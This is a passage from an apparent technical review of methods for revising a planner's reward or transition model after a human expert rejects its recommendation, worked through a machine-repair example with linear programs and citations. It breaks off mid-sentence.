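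These results help less in practice than they seem to. They take the transition probabilities as known, but in a dispute with a technician those are in doubt. When no shared reward fits, the designer can't tell from the theorem whether a probability is wrong or the technician's preferences differ between machines. The results also assume that the complete policies are known. Cao and colleagues note that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward, and after two rejections a planner has barely any estimate of the technician's policy.

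The theorems also assume that the person chooses well, apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and model a person as a reward function and a decision procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable procedure. The technician may replace parts out of habit whatever the rewards are, may love replacing parts for its own sake, or may even want machines to stay broken and be consistently bad at keeping them that way.

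Watching the technician on more machines doesn't rule out the strange pairs, so the problem is worse than the one Amin and Singh solved. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The programs for the strange pairs are about as short as any that fit the behaviour, since they can build the pairs directly from it. Reversing both the rewards and the procedure of a sensible pair adds almost nothing to the program's length. They argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of a person is longer because it has to include the details of human bias.

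Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what people want or how well they reason, and that observation alone can't supply these. In the repair problem, some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that the technician wants the machine to work and answers honestly. Khan's thesis relies on a much stronger one, that the expert's choice is correct. An explanation followed by a conversation gives the designer more evidence than behaviour alone, but what people say about their own values also varies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which it changed with the order of the questions.

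### When the disagreement is about outcomes

A person who reasons well can still choose badly if they are wrong about what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such mistaken beliefs from behaviour. They assume that a person's actions are close to optimal given that person's beliefs about the transition function, and they look for the beliefs that best explain the actions. This requires several tasks with known rewards and different goals. With only one task, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did.

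Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. The researchers found that the players' actions would have made more sense if the game ran slower, as if they underestimated gravity. Software that worked out where each player was trying to go, and chose the action that would take the craft there, reduced crashes and increased successful landings. On a seven-point scale, the players' agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

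A simulation in the same paper is more relevant to revising a planner. The researchers applied a standard method to simulated people with false beliefs. When the method assumed that those beliefs were true, it learned the wrong rewards. Learning the beliefs first, from tasks with known rewards, let it recover accurate rewards. Learning the beliefs and rewards together did better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

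A designer can follow the same order with the technician, without any software. The designer first asks whether the technician would run the test if it were free. A technician who would still replace the part at once must think that the test doesn't improve the odds, whatever they think a repair is worth. If they would accept a free test, the designer can raise the price until they refuse. The price at which they switch equals $(q-p)(S-F)$, the amount that the technician thinks the test adds. Asking how often each kind of repair works then separates the technician's probabilities from their rewards. The designer still has to find out whose probabilities are right, a problem that Reddy and colleagues didn't face because they assumed that the real dynamics were known.

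Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, show that a false belief can make a reward revision impossible to get right. They describe a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state but has mixed up which switch does what. Any reward function that looks right to the user therefore makes the machine press the unsafe switch, and any that leads to the safe state looks wrong to the user. No reward function works in both the user's model and the system's, so searching for the user's "true" reward function can't succeed.

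A feedback constraint makes things worse here. Suppose the planner recommends the switch that really leads to safety, and the user rejects it and names the other. If the designer satisfies the constraint by changing the rewards, the unsafe state has to be worth at least as much as the safe one. The user wanted safety but would get a planner with no preference for it, both in this case and in any other situation that uses the same rewards, even one where the user understands the controls perfectly.

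Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the system try to meet the user's expectations instead. They define an expectation as a limit on how often the process visits certain states, so that "never enter the unsafe state" means an occupancy frequency of zero. Expectations transfer between the user's model and the system's, unlike rewards or preferred actions. Their software starts from the reward function that the user wrote and a model of the user's beliefs. It treats states that every optimal policy visits in that model as possible goals, and states that no optimal policy visits as possibly forbidden. It then looks for a policy that meets all these possible expectations in the system's model. If it can't find one, it asks the user whether the robot needs to visit or avoid particular states.

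They tested this on five kinds of navigation task, with grids of up to 144 squares. The software needed an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, depending on the task, and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of an earlier method, which infers one reward function for both models, violated between roughly one and six expectations per task. The test favored the new method because a program answered the questions with perfect accuracy, and the software already had the user's beliefs and a correct model of the task. A designer working with a technician has neither those beliefs nor a correct model, but can still ask about outcomes. If the technician says that an hour of downtime is acceptable but a second visit isn't, that preference holds whichever probabilities turn out to be right.

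### Correcting the user instead of the model

If the user's beliefs are the problem, the system can correct the user and leave its own model unchanged. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) defines an explanation as a small set of corrections to the user's picture of the task that would make the recommended plan optimal in the user's eyes. The system finds these corrections using an estimate of that picture. The paper's example is the Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this sees the tucking as a wasted step. The system only needs to tell the user that moving requires a tucked arm, and can leave other differences between its model and the user's picture uncorrected.

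Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, apply the idea to MDPs. The user and the system may differ about transition probabilities, rewards or the discount factor, and an explanation replaces some of the user's values with the system's. They also show that the action a user objects to can reveal little about the cause of the objection. A warehouse robot makes a detour to its docking station to recharge, and a new employee asks why. Explaining that the station recharges the robot doesn't help if the employee wrongly believes the battery is full, because that belief concerns the robot's current state rather than the action.

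If a technician in the repair problem believes that immediate replacement works 80% of the time, reconciliation would mean telling them that the right figure is 60%. A technician who accepts this will no longer object. But if 80% was right, the system has talked the technician out of the better action and lost the objection that could have exposed the error. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the system's model "need not be the ground truth" and that a longer dialogue might show that the system has to update its own model, but the paper's method changes only the user's model.

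In recent work, information still goes from the system to the user. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends reconciliation to tasks that mix discrete decisions with continuous change, such as controlling the water level in a tank, and to cases where the planner finds that no plan can work. The software then shows the user a smallest set of constraints that can't all hold together. An operator who knows that a new pump has made one of those constraints obsolete could dispute that exact constraint and supply the information that would make the task solvable. To use this reply, the system would also have to check the operator's claim and correct its own model.

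The search for differences would be just as useful in that step, because it finds the few numbers that cause the disagreement. In the repair problem, the success rate is 0.6 in the model and 0.8 in the technician's view, and which one should change depends on the evidence for each. If the 0.6 comes from six successes in ten recorded repairs, the technician may well be right, since a true rate of 0.8 would produce six or fewer successes in ten about one time in eight. If it comes from 60 successes in 100 repairs, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap, and the designer should ask whether this machine differs from those in the log before concluding that the technician is mistaken.

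## Changing the reward function to fit a rejection

Suppose the designer has compared the model's success rates with the repair log, found nothing wrong, and concluded that the technician must value the outcomes differently. The designer then has to change the reward for a working machine, the reward for a failed repair or the cost of the test. Khan's algorithm for MDPs can't do this because it assumes the rewards are correct. Methods that can come mostly from inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal and gives algorithms for choosing one.

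### Why rewards are easier to revise than probabilities

Rewards enter an action value only through multiplication and addition. Let $x_i(s,a)$ be the occupancy frequency of the reward $r_i$ (a count of visits, as in Khan's explanations) for someone who takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a fixed policy. The action value is then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i x_i(s,a)\, r_i$$

The counts depend on the transition function and the policy, so they stay the same when the designer changes a reward. If the planner recommended $a$ and the user prefers $u$, the feedback constraint with a margin $m$ becomes

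$$\sum_i \big( x_i(s,u) - x_i(s,a) \big)\, r_i \ge m$$

This is a linear inequality in the rewards. In the repair problem, with $S$ for a successful repair, $F$ for a failed one and $c$ for the cost of the test, the inequality is $c - 0.3\,(S-F) \ge m$. Each further rejection adds an inequality of the same form. Finding the best point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) collects constraints this way across episodes and solves a linear program for a reward function that fits them all.

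The inequalities can greatly narrow the possible rewards. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example with a small grid of white and shaded cells. The policy is optimal in every cell exactly when a white cell's reward isn't positive and a shaded cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one.

The counts assume that later actions stay the same. If new rewards lead the planner to choose different later actions, the counts change, and the acceptable reward functions may no longer form a region with flat sides (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018, *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*). Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem when it knows the expert's whole policy. After a single rejection, the designer can hold the later actions fixed, solve the program, plan again with the new rewards and check that the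 user's action is still the best. In the repair problem, there is nothing left to choose after a test, so the inequality is exact.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to a revision

Many reward functions usually satisfy the inequalities, so the program needs a way to choose. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate Ng and Russell's choice, which is to maximise

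$$\sum_s \Big( Q(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi(s)} Q(s,a) \Big) - \lambda \sum_i |r_i|$$

while keeping the expert's policy $\pi$ optimal and every reward within a fixed bound. The first part favours rewards under which the expert's action wins by a wide margin. Without the bound, the program could widen the margin forever by scaling up all the rewards. The penalty favours simple reward functions with few non-zero values. Zhu and his co-authors show that when $\lambda$ passes a critical value, the best solution is zero everywhere, so they look for a $\lambda$ just below it. On a grid of 256 squares, their program took 1.65 seconds to find a reward function whose optimal policy matched the true one in 94% of the squares.

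A designer who is revising a model already has a reward function, and most of it is presumably sound. The penalty should therefore apply to the distance from the old rewards, not the distance from zero:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i |r_i - r_i^{\text{old}}| \quad \text{subject to every feedback constraint with margin } m$$

In the repair problem, with $m = 0$, the program has to close the gap of 2.5 between testing and immediate replacement so that the two actions are equal. The smallest change that does this is raising the cost of the test by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5. Changing the reward for success or failure instead would take 8.33 points, because the two actions differ by only 0.3 in how often the repair succeeds, and $2.5/0.3 = 8.33$. A positive margin makes each change slightly larger.

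That change also affects machines the technician never mentioned. With the old cost, the planner tested any machine on which immediate replacement worked less than 76.7% of the time. With the new cost, the cut-off is 60%, so the planner wrongly stops testing the second machine, where replacement works 70% of the time. Penalising the squares of the changes instead spreads the revision over all three rewards ($c = 4.12$, $S = 9.36$, $F = -4.36$), but the cut-off is still 60%.

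The smallest change also depends on how the designer wrote the model. Suppose the model records a working machine as 100 hours of running at 0.1 points an hour, still 10 points in total. Cutting the hourly figure by 0.083 now closes the gap, and the program chooses this change because 0.083 is less than 2.5. A working machine would then be worth only 1.67 points, and immediate replacement −1. If the technician could also leave the machine broken for 0 points, the planner would recommend leaving it.

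The size of a change in the rewards is thus a poor guide to its effect on the advice. Before adopting a revision, the designer can solve the revised model and list the states in which the recommendation changes. The designer can also add recommendations that users have accepted to the program as constraints, so that a revision can't silently undo them.

### When no reward function fits

The technician accepted the test on the second machine, which adds the constraint $c \le 0.2\,(S-F)$. No sensible rewards satisfy both this constraint and the first one, $c \ge 0.3\,(S-F)$. The smallest change that satisfies both makes the test free and a working machine worth as much as a broken one. If each answer must also hold by a margin of 0.1, a failed repair must be worth 2 points more than a successful one, and the test must earn a bonus of half a point.

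If the designer also requires a success to be worth at least one point more than a failure, the program has no solution. This outcome is more useful than a bad solution because it gives the designer a reason to recheck the success rates and the list of variables.

The lack of a solution may be due only to a small error in an estimated probability, though. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a probability slightly above one half is estimated as slightly below it. In a long enough task, no reward function then gives the expert's action the required margin.

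The usual remedy is to let the program violate a constraint at a penalty. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a recent version in which the expert's action should beat each alternative by one unit, and a separate variable for each state and action measures the shortfall. In the repair problem, with no margin and a penalty of 2 per point of shortfall, the program raises the cost of the test to 3. The second machine is then a tie, and testing still beats replacement by 1.5 on the first. A penalty above 12 brings back the free test and the worthless repair. The designer should check the shortfalls as well as the new rewards, since the 1.5-point shortfall shows which answer the model still doesn't fit.

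Zhu and colleagues divide inconsistent behaviour into stretches and fit a separate reward function to each. They test this on a simulated snake that chases a reward, which moves to a random square whenever the snake reaches it. The approach makes sense when goals actually change, but the researchers supplied the time of each change. If a designer chose where to divide a technician's answers, they would learn as little as if they gave each machine its own test cost.

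### Keeping several reward functions in play

A linear program returns one reward function, and the designer may forget how many others would have fitted. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the whole set of possible reward functions, $\mathcal{R}$, and choose a policy that can't turn out much worse than the best one. With $f$ for the occupancy frequencies of the policy they choose and $g$ for those of any rival, they solve

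$$\min_f \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \max_g\, r \cdot g - r \cdot f \Big)$$

The quantity in brackets is the regret, the amount lost by following $f$ when the true rewards are $r$.

Suppose the technician has rejected only the one recommendation, and the designer trusts everything in the model except the cost of the test. The rejection shows the cost is at least 4.5, and the designer is sure it is no more than 8. On a third machine, immediate replacement works half the time and is worth 2.5, while testing is worth $8.5 - c$. Replacement is at most 1.5 points worse than testing, which happens if the cost is 4.5, and testing is at most 2 points worse than replacement, which happens if the cost is 8. So a planner that has to pick one should recommend replacement.

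The system could also ask the technician a question first. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions about whether a reward is above some number, usually the midpoint of the remaining range, which would be 6.25 here. If the technician says that the test costs more than that, replacement is certainly best. If not, testing is at most 0.25 worse than replacement. Asking about 6, the cost at which the advice changes, would show which action is best whatever the answer.

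When there are many rewards, the planner also has to decide which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules. The first is to ask about the reward with the widest remaining range. The second, which they call "current solution", multiplies each range by how often the chosen policy or its strongest rival would collect that reward, and the planner asks about the reward with the largest product. They tested both on 20 random problems with 50 rewards each. With the current-solution rule, the planner needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy, even though the ranges were still 67.8% as wide in total as at the start. Asking about the widest range cut them to 15.6% but reduced the regret more slowly. In a larger problem of allocating computing resources to servers, the planner asked about only 12% of the rewards when using the current-solution rule.

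A simulated user answered all of these questions without error, but a technician would make some mistakes. Regan and Boutilier also warn that people may confuse the immediate reward of an action with the value of what it leads to. A technician who says a test is "worth" 3 points may already be counting the better odds of repair after the test, which the planner would then count again.

Users may find comparisons easier to answer. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* builds on a method by Weng and Zanuttini in which the order of the rewards is known but not their sizes, and the planner asks the user which of two bundles of rewards they prefer. Each answer adds a linear constraint on the rewards. The improved version asks nothing until it has compared all the actions. It then draws 5,000 reward functions that fit the answers so far and asks the question that divides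 them most evenly. It also tolerates small errors early in the calculation. On a handwashing problem similar to the one in Khan's work, these changes cut the average number of questions from about 170 to 71. That is still a lot of questions for users whom the Waterloo group describes as hard to recruit.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also uses preferences between invented sequences of events to narrow down the possible reward weights. It outputs all the weights consistent with those preferences, rather than a single reward function.

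Hard constraints treat every answer as certain. A Bayesian method instead gives each reward function a probability and updates it after each answer. Suppose the designer thinks there is an 80% chance that the test costs 2 and a 20% chance that it costs 5, and assumes that the technician is noisily rational. If the test costs 2, the technician would reject it on the first machine about 8% of the time. If it costs 5, the technician would reject it about 62% of the time. After the rejection, the probability that the test costs 5 rises from 20% to 67%. After the technician accepts the test on the second machine, it falls to 25%.

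The update handles both answers by treating one as a probable mistake, which hides the conflict between them. A designer who wants a warning has to check how likely the answers were before the update. Under the two candidate costs, the chance of getting both answers was about 6%. If immediate replacement works 80% of the time on the first machine and the test costs 2, the chance is about 46%. A Bayesian method can identify that explanation only if the designer included it among the candidates.

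### What a reason adds to a rejection

Benavent and Zanuttini describe a driver whose satnav chooses the shorter of two roads, though the driver prefers the other for its view of a canyon. If the driver says only "take the other road", the satnav can comply and then return to the shorter road at the first opportunity. If the driver also mentions the canyon, the satnav can estimate what the view is worth, allowing for the chance of rain, and stay on the scenic road until the driver has seen it.

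They turned this into extra constraints, in which the user names an action and the outcome they hope for, and tested it with simulated users. When the users gave all their advice at once, naming the hoped-for outcome helped in random problems but made almost no difference on grids, where the outcome was just the next square. In the random problems, fewer than ten corrections, each made after seeing the planner's latest policy, led to better results than an average of 17 preferred actions given all at once.

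*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes ITERS, a system in which users also give reasons. ITERS trains an agent for a while, then shows the user ten of its best attempts according to the current rewards. The user marks a stretch of bad behaviour and explains what was wrong by pointing to a feature of the situation, to the actions, or to a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". ITERS generates 10,000 variations that keep the part the user complained about and randomise the rest. It then trains a neural network to predict how often the user has marked such behaviour, and adds a penalty based on the prediction to the original reward.

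Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks whose reward functions each lacked a penalty. In a small grid, the agent lost a point for moving forward but not for turning, so it turned on the spot and never reached its goal. A highway simulation had no penalty for changing lanes, and a shop simulation had none for deliveries. With the best settings, the agents ended up close to agents trained on the correct rewards. This took an average of 3 marked stretches in the grid, 4.34 in the shop and 123.33 on the highway, where the unwanted behaviour could take many more forms.

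A program simulated the user in every test, and it always marked the right behaviour for the right reason. The researchers ran each setting only three times and didn't compare feedback with and without reasons, so the results don't show how much the reasons helped. They also set the strength of the penalty by hand. On the highway, strengths of 0.5 and 1 were too weak, and 2 worked. In the grid, 0.2 worked worse than 0.1, perhaps because a heavy penalty discouraged good actions too. A mark shows that behaviour is bad but not how bad, so a designer without the correct rewards for comparison would have trouble choosing the strength.

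*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with real people, which comes closest to the full sequence of explanation, rejection and revision. Each participant commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe path across a map. The scouts' four goals were to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore and collect resources. The researchers told the participant what percentage of importance each goal had, but the scouts began by assuming 25% for each. In every round, each scout proposed a route and the participant accepted or rejected it.

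The scouts assumed that people were more likely to accept a route if including it in the plan served the participant's goals better than leaving it out. With $\theta$ for the four weights, $\beta$ for how reliably people choose the better option, and $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ for the expected results on each goal with and without the route, the probability of acceptance is

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \theta \cdot f_{\text{in}}}}{e^{\beta\, \theta \cdot f_{\text{in}}} + e^{\beta\, \theta \cdot f_{\text{out}}}}$$

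After each answer, the software adjusted the weights to make that answer more probable. It then adjusted them further, assuming that the participant was trying to teach the scouts and had picked the most instructive of the eight possible combinations of answers.

Yuan and colleagues divided 135 students equally into three groups. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a sentence about each route's main benefit, and the third saw a fuller account of benefits and drawbacks. They measured how well the scouts' final ranking of the goals matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scores were 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, which means that, ignoring ties, the scouts ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals correctly. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant, and explanations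 had no significant effect on trust.

This is direct evidence that people's rejections can teach a system more after it has explained its recommendations. A participant who knew that a scout was trying to save time could see when it was giving time too much weight. The comparison is weakened, though, by the researchers' decision to drop 13 participants as statistical outliers, on top of 19 who had failed an attention check. The participants were also applying percentages that the researchers had given them, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. Players in a short game may also be more willing to teach the scouts than a technician who needs to fix a broken machine would be to teach a similar system.

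The algorithm also attributes every rejection to the four weights. If a participant rejected a route because they expected an obstacle on it, the algorithm would infer that the participant cared less about the goals along that route.

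## Changing the transition function to fit a rejection

Now suppose that the repair log holds only ten immediate replacements on the first machine, while the technician remembers dozens. The success rate of 0.6 is then the weakest number in the model. The designer can keep the rewards and look for probabilities that make the technician's choice the best one. With $p$ for the chance that immediate replacement works and $q$ for the chance after a test, the feedback constraint is

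$$15\,(q-p) \le 2$$

Besides raising $p$ to 0.767, the designer can now lower $q$ from 0.9 to 0.733, or raise $p$ and lower $q$ by 0.083 each. The inequality is linear, so a linear program can handle it as it handles rewards. But it is linear only because a single uncertain event decides the value of each action. Most plans depend on several events in a row, and multiplying their probabilities generally makes the inequality nonlinear.

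### Products of probabilities

Take another machine, whose repair has two stages. The technician has to free the old part, which works with probability $u$, and then fit the new one, which works with probability $v$. Trouble at either stage means a failed repair, so the attempt is worth $15uv - 5$ points. The technician could instead send the machine to a workshop, which is worth 1 point. The model has $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.7$, so the planner values the attempt at 3.4 and recommends it. The technician prefers the workshop, which gives the constraint

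$$uv \le 0.4$$

The pairs $(1, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 1)$ both satisfy this. Their midpoint, $(0.7, 0.7)$, doesn't, because its product is 0.49. The set of acceptable models is therefore not convex, meaning that a straight line between two acceptable models can pass through unacceptable ones. If two colleagues each give estimates of $u$ and $v$ that support the technician's choice, the average of their estimates may still contradict it.

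When only the rewards change and later actions stay fixed, any average of two acceptable reward functions is also acceptable. A search that improves its solution in small steps will then reach the best one. In a non-convex problem, the search can stop at a solution that no small step improves, even though a much better one exists.

### Revising one level at a time

Khan and colleagues get around this in their 2013 paper by never changing two probabilities that multiply each other at the same time. Their algorithm takes the rewards and the discount factor as correct. The expert's feedback is a list of pairs, each naming a state $s$ and the action $a^{*}$ that the expert considers best there. The algorithm looks for the transition function that gives those actions the largest margin $m$:

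$$\max_{T,\,m}\; m \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,a^{*}) \ge Q(s,a) + m$$

for every pair on the list and every other action $a$. If $m$ comes out at zero or more, the revised model agrees with the expert. If the expert's answers conflict, $m$ is negative, and the program has found the model whose worst violation is smallest.

In diagnosis and course advising, each test or course gets a result at most once, because repeating a test is assumed to give the same answer. Khan and colleagues' method depends on this, and sorts the states into levels by how many results are already in. Every action moves the process up a level, so no state recurs, and a path through the task uses only one probability from each level. If the algorithm changes the probabilities in one level and holds the others fixed, each action value is a constant plus a weighted sum of the changing probabilities.

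The algorithm finds the weights by working backwards, first computing the value of every state in the level after the one it is changing. The weight on reaching such a state is its discounted value multiplied by the fixed probabilities of getting that far from the expert's state. In the two-stage repair, $u$ belongs to the first level and $v$ to the second. With $u$ held at 0.8, the attempt is worth $12v - 5$ and the constraint is $v \le 0.5$. With $v$ held at 0.7, the constraint is $u \le 0.571$.

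The algorithm starts from random probabilities, solves a linear program for each level in turn, and repeats the cycle until the margin stops growing. If the margin is still negative, the algorithm restarts from new random probabilities.

The margin never falls from one program to the next, because each program could keep the probabilities it was given, but the algorithm can still stop without finding a model that agrees with the expert. Suppose the expert prefers the two-stage repair and the algorithm starts with $u$ and $v$ both at 0. Changing either one alone leaves the product at 0, so the algorithm stops there, although setting both to 1 would be best. Restarts make this problem less likely to matter, but after many failed restarts the designer still can't tell whether the expert's answers are inconsistent or the search has missed a model that fits them.

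The treatment of later actions is weaker. The weights, like the counts in a reward revision, are valid only for a fixed policy, and the pseudo-code of Khan and colleagues doesn't specify when the algorithm should plan again. Suppose that $p$ is known to be 0.6, and that a workshop will take the first machine under warranty, for 7 points, once the technician has a test result. The planner currently prefers to replace the part after a test, which is worth 8.5. If the algorithm keeps that policy and lowers $q$ to 0, testing is worth −7, and replacing the part immediately is better by 11 points. But a planner that solves the revised model will send the tested machine to the workshop. Testing is then worth 5 and immediate replacement 4, so the planner recommends the test again. The guarantee that the margin never falls holds only while the later actions stay the same.

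More seriously, nothing in the objective refers to the old model. In the original repair problem, the first linear program raises $p$ to 1, because that widens the margin most, and the second lowers $q$ to 0. The margin is now 17 points, and in the revised model immediate replacement always works and replacement after a test never does. Adding the technician's acceptance of the test on the second machine helps only a little. If the two machines share $q$, the best margin is 7.5 points, with $q$ at 0.63 and immediate replacement succeeding at a rate of 1 on the first machine and 0 on the second. The ten entries in the repair log are enough to refute the rate of 1.

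In their 2010 plan, Khan and colleagues proposed using the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) to measure how far each update moved the model. In 2013, the researchers used it only to evaluate the revised model, and the algorithm itself doesn't use it to make revisions.

The levels also limit where the algorithm applies. If a technician can retry a failed replacement with the same chance of success, the probability of success within two attempts is $1-(1-p)^2$. Then $p$ appears twice on one path, and the action value is no longer linear in $p$. The handwashing planner, which may have to repeat a prompt, has this problem too.

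### Models too large to list

Sorting states into levels doesn't help when there are millions of states. Khan and colleagues therefore adapted the algorithm to factored models, in which a few shared probabilities apply to many states. The adapted algorithm changes one family of probabilities at a time instead of one level. A family describes how the result of one test depends on its parent variables. A technician runs each test at most once, so each path contains at most one probability from a family, and the action values are again linear in the family that is changing.

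Exact value iteration would visit every state to compute the values, so Khan and colleagues use Monte Carlo value iteration, which other researchers designed for POMDPs with continuous states. It stores a policy graph instead of a table of values. Each node is an action, and each arrow leads to the next action for a particular result, such as "if the voltage is low, check the power supply". To value a state, the software simulates a number of runs from each node, averages the rewards, and keeps the node with the highest average. It builds the graph backwards from the end of the task, adding one node at a time for each state in a chosen sample. The sample should include the states that can directly follow those in the expert's feedback, since the feedback constraints depend on the values of these next states.

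### Tests on invented problems and factory logs

The first experiments used invented recommendation problems with four tests. Khan and colleagues drew a transition function and a reward function at random as the true model, then took some "expert" answers from its optimal policy. Many different models would give the same answers in every state, so the researchers compared the revised model with 100 of these. Three measures improved as the number of answers grew: the KL divergence, the share of states in which the models recommended the same action, and the reward that the revised policy earned under the true probabilities.

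The second set of experiments used a diagnosis problem with four possible causes of a fault and four tests. Each test carried a small penalty, a correct diagnosis earned a large reward, and a wrong one brought a large penalty. Khan and colleagues revised the same problem in a flat form, where every state has its own probabilities, and in a factored form. The factored version gave better results. The revised flat model fit the expert's answers but was further from the true model than the initial one.

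Khan and colleagues attribute this to the loss of structure. In the flat form, the algorithm can change the chance of a positive test in one state without changing it in another state where the test should behave the same way. The objective probably made matters worse, since it rewards wide margins and doesn't penalize distance from the starting model. The result shows that a model can agree with every answer an expert has given and still be worse than before. Replacing exact value iteration with the Monte Carlo version, using half of the remaining states, also made the factored results worse, while sampling more states improved them.

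The largest experiment used records of 157 diagnostic sessions logged by a manufacturing company over seven weeks. The sessions produced a network of 115 tests and 82 root causes. Only 20 sessions contained a long enough sequence of tests to show a preference, and these gave 32 constraints. After Khan and colleagues removed the parts of the network that no constraint involved, 54 tests and 30 causes remained, in seven separate sub-networks. The largest had 15 tests and 10 causes. Each test can be positive, negative or not yet done, so the 15 tests alone give $3^{15}$ states, or over 14 million.

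Nobody knew the true probabilities for these machines, so the researchers sampled 100 models that satisfied all 32 constraints, treated these as the truth, and gave the algorithm only some of the constraints. The revised models moved closer to the sampled ones, agreed with them on more actions and earned more reward. This is evidence that some of the technicians' choices help to predict the rest. The comparison included no real fault rates, so it provides no evidence about how often the machines' faults really occur.

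The results are also noisy. Khan attributes the high standard deviation in the share of matching recommendations to checking only 100 randomly chosen states. Because of the Monte Carlo approximation, the algorithm often found no model that satisfied the constraints, and after ten restarts the researchers kept the model that violated them least.

For a designer whose recommendation was rejected, the source of the constraints matters more than the noise. The 32 constraints came from the order in which technicians ran tests while building the network, not from rejected explanations. A technician who started with the nearest meter for convenience would have produced the same kind of constraint as one who had a good reason for the order. The algorithm also treated the rewards as fixed, so it could respond to a choice only by changing a probability.

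### An earlier method for diagnostic networks

The effect of that assumption is easier to see in the group's earlier method, which used the same factory logs. Khan, Poupart and Agosta (2011), in *Automated Refinement of Bayes Networks' Parameters based on Test Ordering Constraints*, revise a Bayesian network, a model of which causes make which test results likely. It contains no rewards and no plans. They assume that the expert always runs the test that leaves the least uncertainty about the cause, which they measure by the Gini impurity:

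$$GI(C \mid T) = \sum_t \Pr(t) \sum_c \Pr(c \mid t)\,\big(1 - \Pr(c \mid t)\big)$$

Suppose a fault has two equally likely causes. A test that comes back positive for 90% of faults with the first cause and 10% with the second has an impurity of 0.18. A test with 70% and 30% has an impurity of 0.42, so an expert who follows the rule runs the first test. Swapping the 90% and 10% would leave the first test just as informative, but a test halfway between the two versions would be positive half the time for either cause, making it useless, with an impurity of 0.5. The probabilities for which the expert would choose the first test therefore form two separate regions, and a search that takes small steps within one cannot reach the other.

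The 2011 method can move between the regions without following a straight line. It treats the unknown probabilities as random variables and the constraint as one more variable, with the value "satisfied". It then uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time given the current values of the rest, to produce many candidate models, and keeps the most probable one that satisfies every constraint. Khan and colleagues also tried two faster variants, one that accepts only improvements and one that moves on to another variable after too many rejected draws. An extension allows for experts who make mistakes.

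Unlike the later algorithm for MDPs, this method can learn from test results as well as from the expert's choices. On a network with three causes and three tests, using both gave models closer to the true one than using choices alone, and choices alone did better than results alone. The order was the same on the factory network, though Khan and colleagues report large variation there, which is unsurprising with so few constraints.

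In his thesis, Khan applies both methods to the same 32 constraints, although they assume different goals for the technicians. Suppose a technician runs a one-minute test before a more informative one that takes an hour. The Bayesian-network method leaves out time, so it will change the probabilities until the short test looks more informative. The MDP method can account for the choice through the cost of the long test, but if the designer has set that cost too low, it will also distort the probabilities.

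### Staying close to the old model

Formal verification, which checks mathematically that a system has a required property, offers a different way to choose among revisions. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011), in *Model repair for probabilistic systems*, start from a probabilistic model that fails to satisfy a property, such as a limit on the chance of reaching a bad state. They look for the smallest change that makes the model satisfy the property, altering only the transitions of controllable states. This is a nonlinear optimisation problem.

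For the two-stage repair, the revised model would have to give the attempt at most a 40% chance of success. Minimising the sum of the squared changes moves $u$ from 0.8 to about 0.70 and $v$ from 0.7 to about 0.57. If only the second stage can change, $v$ falls to 0.5. Maximising the margin would instead set $u$ or $v$ to 0. The smallest change can still be a poor guide, as it was for rewards, but it at least takes the model's existing values into account.

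*Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) extends the problem to MDPs and gives approximate methods for solving it. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues found that none of the existing approaches could handle large models and proposed one that can, but only for Markov chains (MDPs without choices).

If a revised model of a network protocol requires a lower chance of collision, verification engineers can often rebuild the protocol to achieve it. The designer of an advisory system doesn't have this option, since changing the probability of a successful repair to 0.4 in the model doesn't change how often repairs succeed. A revised probability in an advisory system is a claim about the world, and the designer should compare it with the records.

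Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, build the records into the method. They know the rewards and have a set of observed transitions from an expert who is close to optimal. Their program minimises

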